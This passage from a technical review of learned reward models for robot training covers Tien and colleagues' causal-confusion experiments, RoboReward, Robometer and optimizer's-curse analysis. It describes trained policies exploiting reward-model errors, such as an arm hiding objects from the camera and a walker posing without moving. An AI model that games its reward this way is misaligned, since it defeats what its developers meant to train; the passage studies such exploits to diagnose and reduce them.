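Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, and $\Phi$ can be any function that has the same value in all starting states. Over an endless rollout, the added and subtracted $\Phi$ terms cancel, apart from a constant, so the best policies stay the same.

This result requires comparisons that cover every state the robot can reach. Skalse and colleagues also considered learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. If the reachable states differ greatly between the two, the reward in the new states depends mostly on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to choose some functions over others when both fit the data. Much the same should apply within a single environment if people have scored only a small part of the reachable states. In the unscored states, the network's tendency to extrapolate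 in straight lines, or its random initial weights, can determine the reward.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found that chance plays a large part. They built six small grid tasks with misleading coincidences. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water and observes the ripples that form when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, although stopping anywhere would calm the water.

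Each method was run with five random seeds. The differences between methods came mainly from how many of the five reward models had learned the coincidence instead of the goal. In a task with a row of lava to cross, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8). A method that chose its comparisons more carefully averaged 17.7 (standard deviation 2.0), but with so few seeds this is weak evidence that it was better.

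### Delusions on a real arm and in simulation

Cabi and colleagues report delusions on their real arm. In early rounds, before the sketches covered enough of the possible states, policies often exploited high rewards for undesired behaviour. The team responded by sketching some of the episodes where this happened. This meant that someone had to notice a delusion in the robot's behaviour before the team could correct it.

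Xu and Denil documented specific exploits in simulation. In one task, a two-legged walker had to move forward with its upper body raised. In two others, a robot arm with four objects in a tray had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. For training data, they recorded policies at stages of learning from random movement to final skill, with 50 rollouts each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. They labelled the states with the simulator's reward and trained a network to predict it from camera images.

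The policies that trained on these predictions found a different exploit in each task:

- The walker held a walking pose without moving, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- The lifting arm dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward again stayed high.
- The stacking arm positioned itself so that it hid all the objects from the camera.

The arm's tricks resemble the one that fooled OpenAI's raters, but here the labels did not cause the problem. The simulator had the position of every object and would have given the correct reward for each of these frames. The training recordings presumably contained few similar frames, so the network extrapolated.

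The experiment also made exploitation somewhat easier than it would be on a real robot. Xu and Denil gave the policy exact positions but gave the reward model only images, so the policy could track objects that the images did not show. They then added a second network that suppresses rewards in unfamiliar states, which lowered the false rewards in all three examples.

### High accuracy and low success

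Testing the reward model on judgements left out of its training can fail badly to reveal such problems, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They studied three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with the fingertip of a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

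Each task came with a reward formula, which the team treated as the true reward. They trained an expert policy on it and recorded rollouts in which random actions replaced the expert's at six different rates, from never to always. The team then used the formula to label the better rollout in each pair. The largest dataset had 324 rollouts, and pairing each with every other gave 52,326 comparisons. That number overstates the evidence, since each rollout appears in 323 comparisons and the pairs contain no behaviour beyond what is in the 324 rollouts.

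The reward model had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and took positions, forces and similar measurements as input instead of images. The team tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other rollouts. They then trained one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward, each for a million steps with three random seeds. Where a table cell has two values, the first is for the policy trained on the reward model and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

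| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success rate | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In each task, the reward model predicted a higher return for the policy that did worse. This shows that policy training worked but maximised the wrong reward.

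In the feeding task, the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparison pairs to 43.7% with 7,140. In the reaching task, going from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised success only from 4% to 10%, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success in the scratching task never got above 1.3%.

### A signed distance and a spinning arm

The feeding robot's error is the rail example in a more realistic setting. Let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. A reward for being close to the mouth is $-|d|$, which equals $d$ everywhere in front of the mouth. With the spoon 10 cm in front, both formulas give −10. With the spoon 10 cm behind, $-|d|$ still gives −10, but $d$ gives +10.

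Most recorded rollouts approached the mouth from the front, and few included movement behind the head. The reward model learned something close to the signed formula. Tien and colleagues found that its output had a nearly constant slope with respect to the spoon's position, whereas the slope of a correct reward would reverse at the mouth. The trained policy therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The robot still succeeded in 60% of trials by the simulator's measure, so the success rate alone understates how bad the behaviour was.

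The reaching arm folded up and spun rapidly, ignoring the target. The reward model had correctly ranked a rollout with a folded arm below one in which the arm reached the target. But faster rotation correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the model had learned a small positive weight on rotation speed. If that weight is 0.02, a speed of 5 adds 0.1 to the reward, which rarely changes a comparison, but a speed of 100 adds 2, enough to outweigh the reward lost by missing the target. Few training or test rollouts reached such speeds, so the test could not expose the error.

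In the scratching task, the model put too much weight on the commands to two of the robot's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while keeping the tool near the itch. The model also learned a signed distance, as in the feeding task.

### Irrelevant and missing inputs

The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors. Eight of the reward model's 13 inputs describe other things, such as joint angles and rotation speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed these *distractor features*, the trained policies performed much better. Adding them back made performance worse, almost in proportion to the number added. Removing the distractors also improved the reward model's test accuracy slightly, but across the experiments test accuracy predicted policy performance poorly.

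In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help because the signed distance comes from the spoon's position. The reward needs that input, so a team cannot delete it as it could an input it knew to be irrelevant.

Missing inputs cause a different error. The team removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, so the model could measure the spoon's distance to the mouth but not whether any food reached it. The trained robot brought the spoon close to the patient's face and spilled the food. It succeeded in 4.0% of trials, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which gave too much weight to distance and to some irrelevant movements of the robot.

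The 97.3% is surprising next to the 60.3% in the main feeding experiment, but the comparison with missing inputs appears to have used a larger reward network. Tien and colleagues report that performance on feeding improved steadily with network size when they used the full set of pairs, so the main failure was partly due to network size. On the reaching task, however, performance first improved with a larger network and then dropped below that of the smallest one, and on small datasets larger networks made performance worse.

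Sometimes a reward model has all the information it needs but doesn't learn how to combine it. In a scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model failed to learn this rule from the positions and forces, even with more data, larger networks, perfect comparisons and no distractors. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred sharply improved performance. But providing that input requires a way to detect scratches, which is much of the problem the reward model was supposed to solve.

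### Four kinds of rater noise

So far all the comparisons had been perfect. To simulate human error, Tien and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(B) - G(A))}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the better rollout, and a perfect rater has an infinite $\beta$. $H$ is the number of steps. Unlike in policy training, $\gamma$ here reduces the weight of earlier rewards, to represent a rater who mostly remembers the end of a clip. The team tried four imperfect raters separately:

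- A *stochastic* rater has $\beta = 1$ and errs mainly when two rollouts are almost equally good.
- A *myopic* rater has $\gamma = 0.99$, applied backwards from the end of the clip.
- A *skipping* rater gives no answer when both rollouts are bad.
- A *mistaken* rater gives the wrong answer at random in 10% of cases.

The reward models' test accuracy stayed high with noisy comparisons, but policy performance fell steeply. With the stochastic and skipping raters, accuracy was at least as high as with the perfect rater. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5% that had learned from fewer comparisons.

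The skipping rater is especially informative because it makes no mistakes and only withholds comparisons between bad rollouts. This leaves the reward model with less evidence about which failures are worse, and an untrained policy produces mostly failures. A robot team could easily create this gap by telling annotators to skip pairs in which nothing worthwhile happens.

The stochastic rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, but adding more of its comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, even though the share of errors stayed the same. This is odd, because random errors should average out as data accumulate. A possible explanation is that averaging improves predictions only where there are data, while small errors near the edge of the data can change how steeply the network's predictions rise or fall beyond it.

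Some of the team's measurements fit this account. They compared reward models with the true reward using a standard measure of distance between reward functions. In the feeding task, the model trained on noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward than the model trained on perfect comparisons on the scored behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour that policy training reached. Noise also made the trained policy's behaviour differ more from the scored data in that task, but not in the reaching task with the largest dataset, so the account is incomplete.

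Real raters probably make errors that none of these four captures. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes simulated raters whose error rate depends on features of the behaviour. For example, they make more mistakes when two rollouts look alike, even if one is clearly better. Such errors could cluster where a failure closely resembles a success.

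### A penalty that made matters worse

Since the damage came from behaviour outside the scored data, Tien and colleagues tried charging the policy for leaving it. They trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the scored behaviour from the behaviour that appeared when a policy trained on the reward model. From its output they estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and subtracted it from the reward:

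$$\text{training reward} = \hat{r}(s, a) - \lambda\, D(s, a)$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how unlike the scored data a state and action are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The more common *KL penalty* instead penalises a policy for behaving differently from a starting policy.

The team tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and performance became even worse than without the penalty. Tien and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the discriminator as well. The discriminator stayed fixed during policy training and had only learned to recognise the behaviour of an earlier policy. When the new policy found other unusual behaviour, the discriminator had to extrapolate, just as the reward model did. The failure is therefore evidence against this particular design, and the team expected that other penalties might succeed.

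They also tried collecting comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten rollouts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old rollouts, and updated the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but performance stayed poor. At DeepMind, two or three rounds were usually enough, perhaps because people picked out the episodes that showed a delusion, though the tasks and methods differed in many other ways.

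### What the study leaves open

Formulas generated both the comparisons and the rater errors in these experiments. The study shows that a reward model can fail badly without any human mistakes, but not how often this happens with human judgements. People might notice dangerous robot behaviour that the formula doesn't penalise, or they might introduce other errors. The networks were also tiny by current standards and took short lists of measurements as input. Images contain far more potential distractors, but a network trained on millions of them may already represent objects in ways that make some of these errors less likely.

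The reward model did not fail on every task. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 780 pairs, the reward model scored the worse policy higher. With 7,140 it scored the two policies about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better one clearly higher. The policy trained on this last model still performed poorly, but because of a problem in policy training.

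### What later experiments changed

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used the same running robot and found that even a simple reward can be learned incorrectly if the data are concentrated in the wrong states. The reward model and the policy were trained together, with new comparisons drawn from the current policy's behaviour. The team then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

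McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from one million to eight million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons. With more training, the original policy ran better, but the new policies ran worse. Most clips in the dataset from the longest training showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned too little about the transition from bad to good running, which a new policy has to go through. Tien and colleagues had deliberately included rollouts at every level from random to expert, which may be why their reward model for the same robot turned out well.

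In a second experiment, an agent in a small world with two rooms earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy stayed there, so the dataset had few comparisons involving the outer room, and some reward models gave a false high reward to places in the outer room. New policies went there to collect that reward, and almost as many did substantially worse than the original policy as did better. The original policy had performed well with the same reward model. Averaging five networks removed these failures in this small world.

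This matters for any team that reuses a reward model, for example to train a larger policy or to label old recordings. A good policy from the first round shows only that the reward was adequate along the route this policy took. However, McKinney and colleagues also used synthetic comparisons, and longer training was not linked to worse reward models in their grid worlds.

More recent work extends the findings on distractors to images. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. For picking up the cube, a standard reward model with direct access to measurements was 98% accurate on familiar pairs and 54% accurate after the team swapped the colours. With camera images as input,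 accuracy fell from 83% to 17% for picking up the cube and from 100% to 5% for pulling it. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so the image models were mostly choosing by colour.

The damage was smaller in some tasks. Accuracy on pushing fell only from 100% to 98.7% with measurements as input. But where a model had learned the colour, more comparisons of the same kind did little to correct it. Going from 200 to 2,000 per task helped a standard model trained on two tasks together only marginally, as one would expect when every comparison contains the same coincidence.

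Giving a reason with each comparison helped much more. Hwang and colleagues added the sentence "the cube is larger" and trained the network so that the part of its representation that related to the reason accounted for the choice. In the version that worked best here, the rest of the representation had to contribute equally to both rollouts. When the network took measurements as input and was trained on two tasks, accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 60% to 82% at 1,000 comparisons per task, and to 91% at 2,000. Accuracy still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

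This improves on collecting more comparisons, but a reason can correct only the confusion it addresses. Someone who explains that the spoon is closer to the mouth has not said what should happen behind the head. The comparisons and reasons also came from a program rather than from people, whose explanations will probably be less consistent.

Newer methods still have this problem. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists policies that reach unfamiliar states and exploit accidental correlations as a weakness of learned rewards for robots. Luo and colleagues found, in simulation and on a physical arm, that large reward models that judge video are also vulnerable, even when their overall accuracy looks good.

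## General-purpose reward models trained on too few failures

Most of the reward models described so far learned to score a single task from judgements of it. A *general-purpose reward model* learns from many robots and tasks, and scores video of a rollout against a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table". A team can use it to train a robot on a new task without first collecting scores for that task. But these models learn mostly from recordings of robots that succeeded, and they often overrate robots that fail.

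### From a video to a number

Most general-purpose reward models of 2025 and 2026 start from a *vision-language model*, a network trained on images and text from the internet that can answer questions about a picture or video. Some teams use such a model as it is. One method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a rollout and prompts the model to estimate the progress in each. The shuffling stops the model from simply giving later frames higher values.

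Other teams train the network further on robot data. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a whole rollout as input and rates the final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement, and a 5 means the robot met every requirement. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that gives every frame a progress score between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. To score a frame, it uses eight images spread over the rollout up to that moment.

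### Time as a substitute for scores

People rarely supply the progress labels. For a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the usual label for frame $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

The middle frame therefore gets 0.5, whether the robot was carrying the block or hesitating above it. No one has to label frames by hand, so a team can label a million recordings. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that such labels equate elapsed time with progress. The labels also don't work for failures. A robot that drops a cup in its last frame would get a 1 for that frame, and labelling the recording correctly would require someone to mark where progress rose and fell.

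Robot datasets contain few failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that every failure takes time to record and may damage the robot. Most teams also record data for imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrations, so they filter the failures out. Lee and colleagues drew most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, and counted every demonstration they used from it as a complete success.

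Data from Wang and colleagues suggest that failures are scarce mainly because people control the robot during demonstrations. Their demonstrations contained a mistake in 18 of 1,953 cases of parcel handling and 66 of 959 cases with medicine bottles. When a policy handled the bottles and a person stepped in to correct it, 179 of 244 episodes contained a mistake. A robot in training runs its own policy, so its reward model has to score many more failures than it was trained on.

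### Three reward models against human scores

Tian and colleagues measured how well such models agree with people. They used RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run competing policies on robot arms, write the instructions themselves and score each rollout from 0 to 100. The comparison covered 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each.

The three reward models had learned about failure in different ways. ReWiND had trained on successful demonstrations and on versions of them altered to stand in for failures. GVL used OpenAI's GPT-5 without robot training. Robo-Dopamine was a vision-language model trained further on automatically generated progress labels, and it also received an image of the goal.

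For each rollout, the team added up the predicted rewards of all steps. They then checked whether these sums ordered the rollouts of a task as the human scores did. If $P_c$ is the set of rollout pairs in task $c$ with different human scores, and $D_c$ is the fraction of those pairs that the model orders wrongly, the ordering accuracy is

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

Suppose one task has rollouts with human scores of 0, 40 and 100, which makes three pairs, and the model's only mistake is ranking the 40 above the 100. Another task has a single pair, which the model orders correctly. The model orders three of the four pairs correctly, so $A = 0.75$. Guessing would give about 0.5.

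The three models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. There were 427 picking and placing tasks but only 47 with tools. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be about five percentage points, so the lowest tool-use score would be indistinguishable from guessing.

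Two videos show failures that the models missed. In one, the instruction was to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. Nuts spilled outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In the other, which the team recorded on its own robot, two hands had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still predicted high rewards. Moving the lid towards the table looks like progress, and the models had seen few examples in which such progress came with damage.

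Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically reward behaviour that people would reject. The videos support this, but ordering accuracy alone can't establish it, because a model that scores good rollouts too low also gets pairs wrong. Some errors may also come from summing rewards over rollouts of different lengths. A failure that earns 0.5 per step for 200 steps totals 100, while a success that earns 0.8 per step for 100 steps totals 80.

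### Showing the model what failure looks like

The same team then tested whether examples of failure would help GVL, which can take them as part of its input without retraining. Adding written descriptions of common failures, condensed from the RoboArena evaluators' comments, made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures such as a missed grasp are easy to see, but did not help with tools.

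For the hardest tasks, the model needed information about when the failure happened and how much it mattered. RoboArena has only one score per rollout, so the team had GVL score each pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of frame-by-frame rewards that agreed with the human preference, and used the rewards of the worse rollout as a labelled example of failure. This improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video of a robot dropping a whiteboard wiper, GVL lowered its reward at the drop only when given such an example.

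The failure examples came from the same tasks the team used for testing, so the gain may be smaller on a new task. The experiment also changed only the model's input, so it did not test whether a reward model trained on many real failures would learn to recognise new ones.

### Making failures out of successful videos

RoboReward makes failure examples from videos of successful tasks, without running a robot, by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The first method pairs the same video with instructions that it does not fulfil. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the original instruction gets a 5. An instruction to put the pepper on the shelf gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, and an instruction to clean the pot gets a 1. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans these alternatives, a smaller language model writes one instruction for each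 rating from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The second method keeps the instruction but ends the video early, so the robot appears to have done only part of the task.

With RoboArena's rollouts added, this produced 45,072 training examples, about 16% of them from RoboArena. Another 2,831 examples, each approved by a person, form a benchmark. Lee and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and correct ratings. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini was second with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots, was eleventh with 0.91.

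The benchmark probably favours GPT-5 mini and models trained on its labels, because GPT-5 mini was used to help write the instructions and check the ratings, and the people who approved the examples saw its reasoning. On the RoboArena part, where the ratings come from human scores, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86, slightly worse than the 0.85 of the 8-billion-parameter model that RoboReward started from. RoboReward still had the lowest error there, at 0.77.

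Lee and colleagues also retrained their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, without some of the manufactured examples:

| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on manufactured failures greatly reduced the model's overall error but made no difference to its error on real failures. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that RoboArena, with its single type of robot, is too narrow to teach a model about other robots. That may be right, but the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and manufactured failures of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't test whether the model would recognise a real failure on another robot. A failure manufactured by shortening a video, for instance, can end with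 the gripper halfway to the drawer but not with the gripper slipping off the handle.

### Training real robots on the ratings

The team then used the larger RoboReward model to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm started from a policy that rarely succeeded, and it received one reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows success across 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
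|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward closed much of the gap to human rewards, although with 20 trials the difference between 80% and 90% is only two attempts. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored some attempts too high and others too low. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed and a 2 to one in which the robot opened it. It also gave a 5 to a rollout that ended with the monkey hanging in the air above the towel.

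In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with lower error on held-out rollouts produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, whereas Tien and colleagues had found test accuracy to be a poor guide to policy quality. The difference may come from the range of models, since Lee and colleagues included some that had barely been trained. They also used a training method, DSRL, that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random input to feed it. The robot can therefore only choose among actions that the original policy could already produce, which probably keeps it closer to familiar behaviour than the unrestricted policies of Tien and colleagues.

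### Learning from rollouts that have no score

Robometer uses failures without giving them progress labels. For a successful demonstration, it learns progress from elapsed time, like other models. For a failure, it learns only that the failure is worse than a success at the same task. Liang and colleagues form such comparisons automatically, in three ways:

- They pair two rollouts of the same task with different outcomes.
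- They pair rollouts of two different tasks and use the instruction of one, so the other counts as worse.
- They pair a stretch of successful video with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

The network processes both videos together when it compares them. Training minimises the sum of three losses, one each for the comparison, the progress values and the success probability.

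To test the effect of each part, the team had versions of the model rank failed, mediocre and successful rollouts from robots and scenes outside the training data. The ranking score is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons that used only successful videos raised this to 0.54, and adding failed rollouts raised it to 0.64, so the comparisons contributed more than the failures did. In a simulated kitchen, where the scores were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92, the failures contributed more, but the team had made both the training and the test failures by adding random noise to successful motions.

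The failures used to train Robometer were mostly simulated. According to the appendices of *Robometer* (2026), about 140,000 of the model's 1.06 million training videos come from collections that mix successes and failures. Simulators produced about 102,000 of these. The other 38,000 or so, which include successes, make up 3.6% of the training data. In one of these collections, an automatic system chose the tasks and judged the results, and the team discarded 45% of its rollouts because the instruction or the judgement was wrong.

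### False positives that train the robot

A *false positive* is a failed or unacceptable rollout that the reward model scores as good. Liang and colleagues counted false positives while a real arm learned to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The reward model supplied the rewards and ended each attempt that it classified as successful. The smaller RoboReward model classified 51 attempts as successful, and 45 were false positives. It often gave a 5 when the arm moved the wrong object. Robometer classified 18 attempts as successful, all correctly.

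The reward rule made such mistakes serious. Until the model declared success, the policy received a predicted reward between 0 and 1 at each step, minus one point. An attempt could last 240 steps, so a false success at step 40 let the policy avoid up to 200 further steps of penalties.

About 40 minutes of training raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. So training can improve a robot even when most declared successes are false.

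False positives did more harm in a two-stage task where the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The original policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot. RoboReward often gave this a 5, which moved the robot on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy still dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate to 70%.

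The comparison comes from Robometer's own team and is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues designed to rate finished attempts, because here RoboReward could end an attempt as soon as it gave a 5. A model with a 1% chance of a false success at each of 30 independent checks would wrongly end 26% of failed attempts. But Robometer had no false positives in the same test, so the stopping rule alone doesn't explain the result.

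### More failures or better labels

Tian and colleagues urge teams to keep and publish their failures, and several results support them. In *DenseReward* (2026), a reward model trained on simulated successes, failures and recoveries predicted progress with an average error of 0.081, which rose to 0.131 when its developers left out the failures. Tian and colleagues also respond to the proposal to measure the model's uncertainty instead, arguing that a team with only successes to learn from has little basis for estimating how often the model will mistake a failure for a success.

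But adding more failures is not enough. RoboReward's manufactured failures outnumbered the real ones but did not improve its ratings of real rollouts. GVL learned to judge tool use only when its examples included a reward for each frame. If a thousand videos of spilled nuts each had one low score, the scores would show that something went wrong but not where in the video it happened. A smaller set in which people mark the moment of failure and its severity may be more useful, although no one has yet compared the two at equal cost.

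Some errors have little to do with failure data. When Lee and colleagues had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 describe the video of the closed drawer, it correctly named the objects but described a grasp and a pull that the video did not clearly show. This is a problem of *visual grounding*, the link between a model's output and what is in the images. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists a successor, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which may do better. The survey also lists a benchmark for another weakness, in which reward models give contradictory judgements of the same rollout when the instruction is reworded.

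Robometer gets no force readings, so Liang and colleagues expect it to overlook failures such as a weak grip until they become visible. Missing sensors can't explain the errors in RoboArena, though, because the people who judged those rollouts had no force information either.

Better benchmarks would at least show which remedy works. A common test measures whether predicted progress rises over time in successful videos. A model that only counted frames would get a perfect score, even though it would also report rising progress while a robot spilled nuts. *FailBench* (2026) instead tests whether vision-language models can judge if a robot succeeded.

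In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that covers errors and recovery. It has 3,156 episodes of one type of robot handling parcels and bottles, and annotators marked the frames in which something went wrong. The target progress falls during these frames and rises again afterwards. On bottles, the team's model had an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.035 for an earlier method trained on the same targets.

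This is a better test of whether a model detects a dropped bottle, but it has gaps. Only 263 episodes contain mistakes, and only 26 of those are in the test sets, 25 of them with bottles. The marked errors cover about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so a model could miss them with little effect on its average error. How far progress falls for each error depends on how long the error lasts and how fast progress was rising before it, not on how serious it is. Every episode ends in success, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model accepts a rollout that ends in failure.

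## Why optimisation finds the reward model's errors

A reward model can be right about nearly everything people scored and still train a bad policy, like the spinning arm of Tien and colleagues. The predicted reward of a behaviour $x$ is its true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r(x) = r^*(x) + e(x)$$

Training uses only the sum of the true reward and the reward model's error, so it reinforces behaviour with a large positive error in the same way as behaviour with a high true reward.

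### Picking the highest score

Suppose a robot has $n$ equally good ways of doing a task. The reward model scores each with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Any single score is right on average, but the highest of the $n$ scores is usually too high, because a behaviour comes top by having a large positive error. *Optimizer's Curse* (2020), a set of lecture notes, compares this to taking the best grade from $n$ exams. The average excess is

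$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i e_i\right] = m_n\,\sigma$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 for $n = 10$ and 2.51 for $n = 100$. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula

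$$m_n \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

which comes to 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.87 for a million. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the top score among 100 equally good behaviours is about 0.25 too high. The excess grows slowly, though. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles it.

The winner's estimate is less inflated when the alternatives really differ in quality. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice between three alternatives when $\sigma = 1$. If all three are equally good, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The excess falls to 0.54 if their true values are one unit apart, and to 0.21 if they are two units apart, when the best alternative wins 92% of the time. This suggests that errors in the reward model matter more late in training. Early on, a robot's attempts vary widely in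 quality, and those differences outweigh the errors. Once most attempts are about equally good, the errors determine which ones training reinforces.

If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation $q$, the benefit and the excess have simple formulas:

$$\text{true gain} = m_n\,\frac{q^2}{\sqrt{q^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{excess} = m_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{q^2+\sigma^2}}$$

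With $q = \sigma$, the top-scored of 100 behaviours is $1.77\sigma$ better than average, and its score is too high by the same amount. Both numbers increase with $n$, so under these assumptions searching harder makes the predicted reward more optimistic but never makes the behaviour worse. The true reward can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, such as when a few behaviours have far larger errors than the rest, as with reward delusions.

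Independent errors are probably the least realistic assumption. A network gives similar behaviours similar scores, so their errors are similar too. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the excess shrinks to $m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because an error that all behaviours share can't affect which one is selected. A correlation of 0.75 halves the excess. Errors can also be shared within groups. If 1,000 rollouts fall into ten groups and all rollouts in a group share one error, the excess is about $1.5\sigma$, the same as for ten independent candidates, instead of $3.2\sigma$.

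A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors only when similar rollouts share them. If a rollout scores too highly because of a glitch in one camera frame, similar rollouts won't, so the policy can't learn to repeat the error. But if every rollout in which the gripper hides the object scores too highly, the policy can earn undeserved reward by hiding the object each time.

### Moving to states that are rare in the data

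Picking from a list leaves the list unchanged, whereas a policy in training also changes which states the robot visits. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted as usual. *Correlated Proxies* uses this distribution, called the *occupancy measure*, to write the return, scaled to an average per step, as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

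The gap between predicted and true return is then the average error in the states that the policy visits. Write $d_D$ for the corresponding shares in the scored data. Multiplying and dividing by $d_D$, and replacing the resulting ratio by its largest value, gives

$$\left|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} d_\pi\,|e| \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi}{d_D}}_{\text{coverage ratio}} \times \sum_{s,a} d_D\,|e|$$

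The last sum is the average error on the scored data, which is roughly what a team measures on held-out scores. The coverage ratio is how many times more often the new policy visits some state than that state appears in the data.

Suppose the reward model is perfect except in states that make up 0.1% of the data, where it predicts 1 too much. The average test error is then only 0.001. A policy that stays in these states has a coverage ratio of 1,000, so the bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$, which matches the actual error at every step. Over a rollout of 200 steps, the undiscounted predicted return is 200 too high. If the policy spends only half its time in these states, the average error per step is 0.5.

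If the policy visits a state that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This applies to the gripper on the rail, because nobody scored it past 60 cm.

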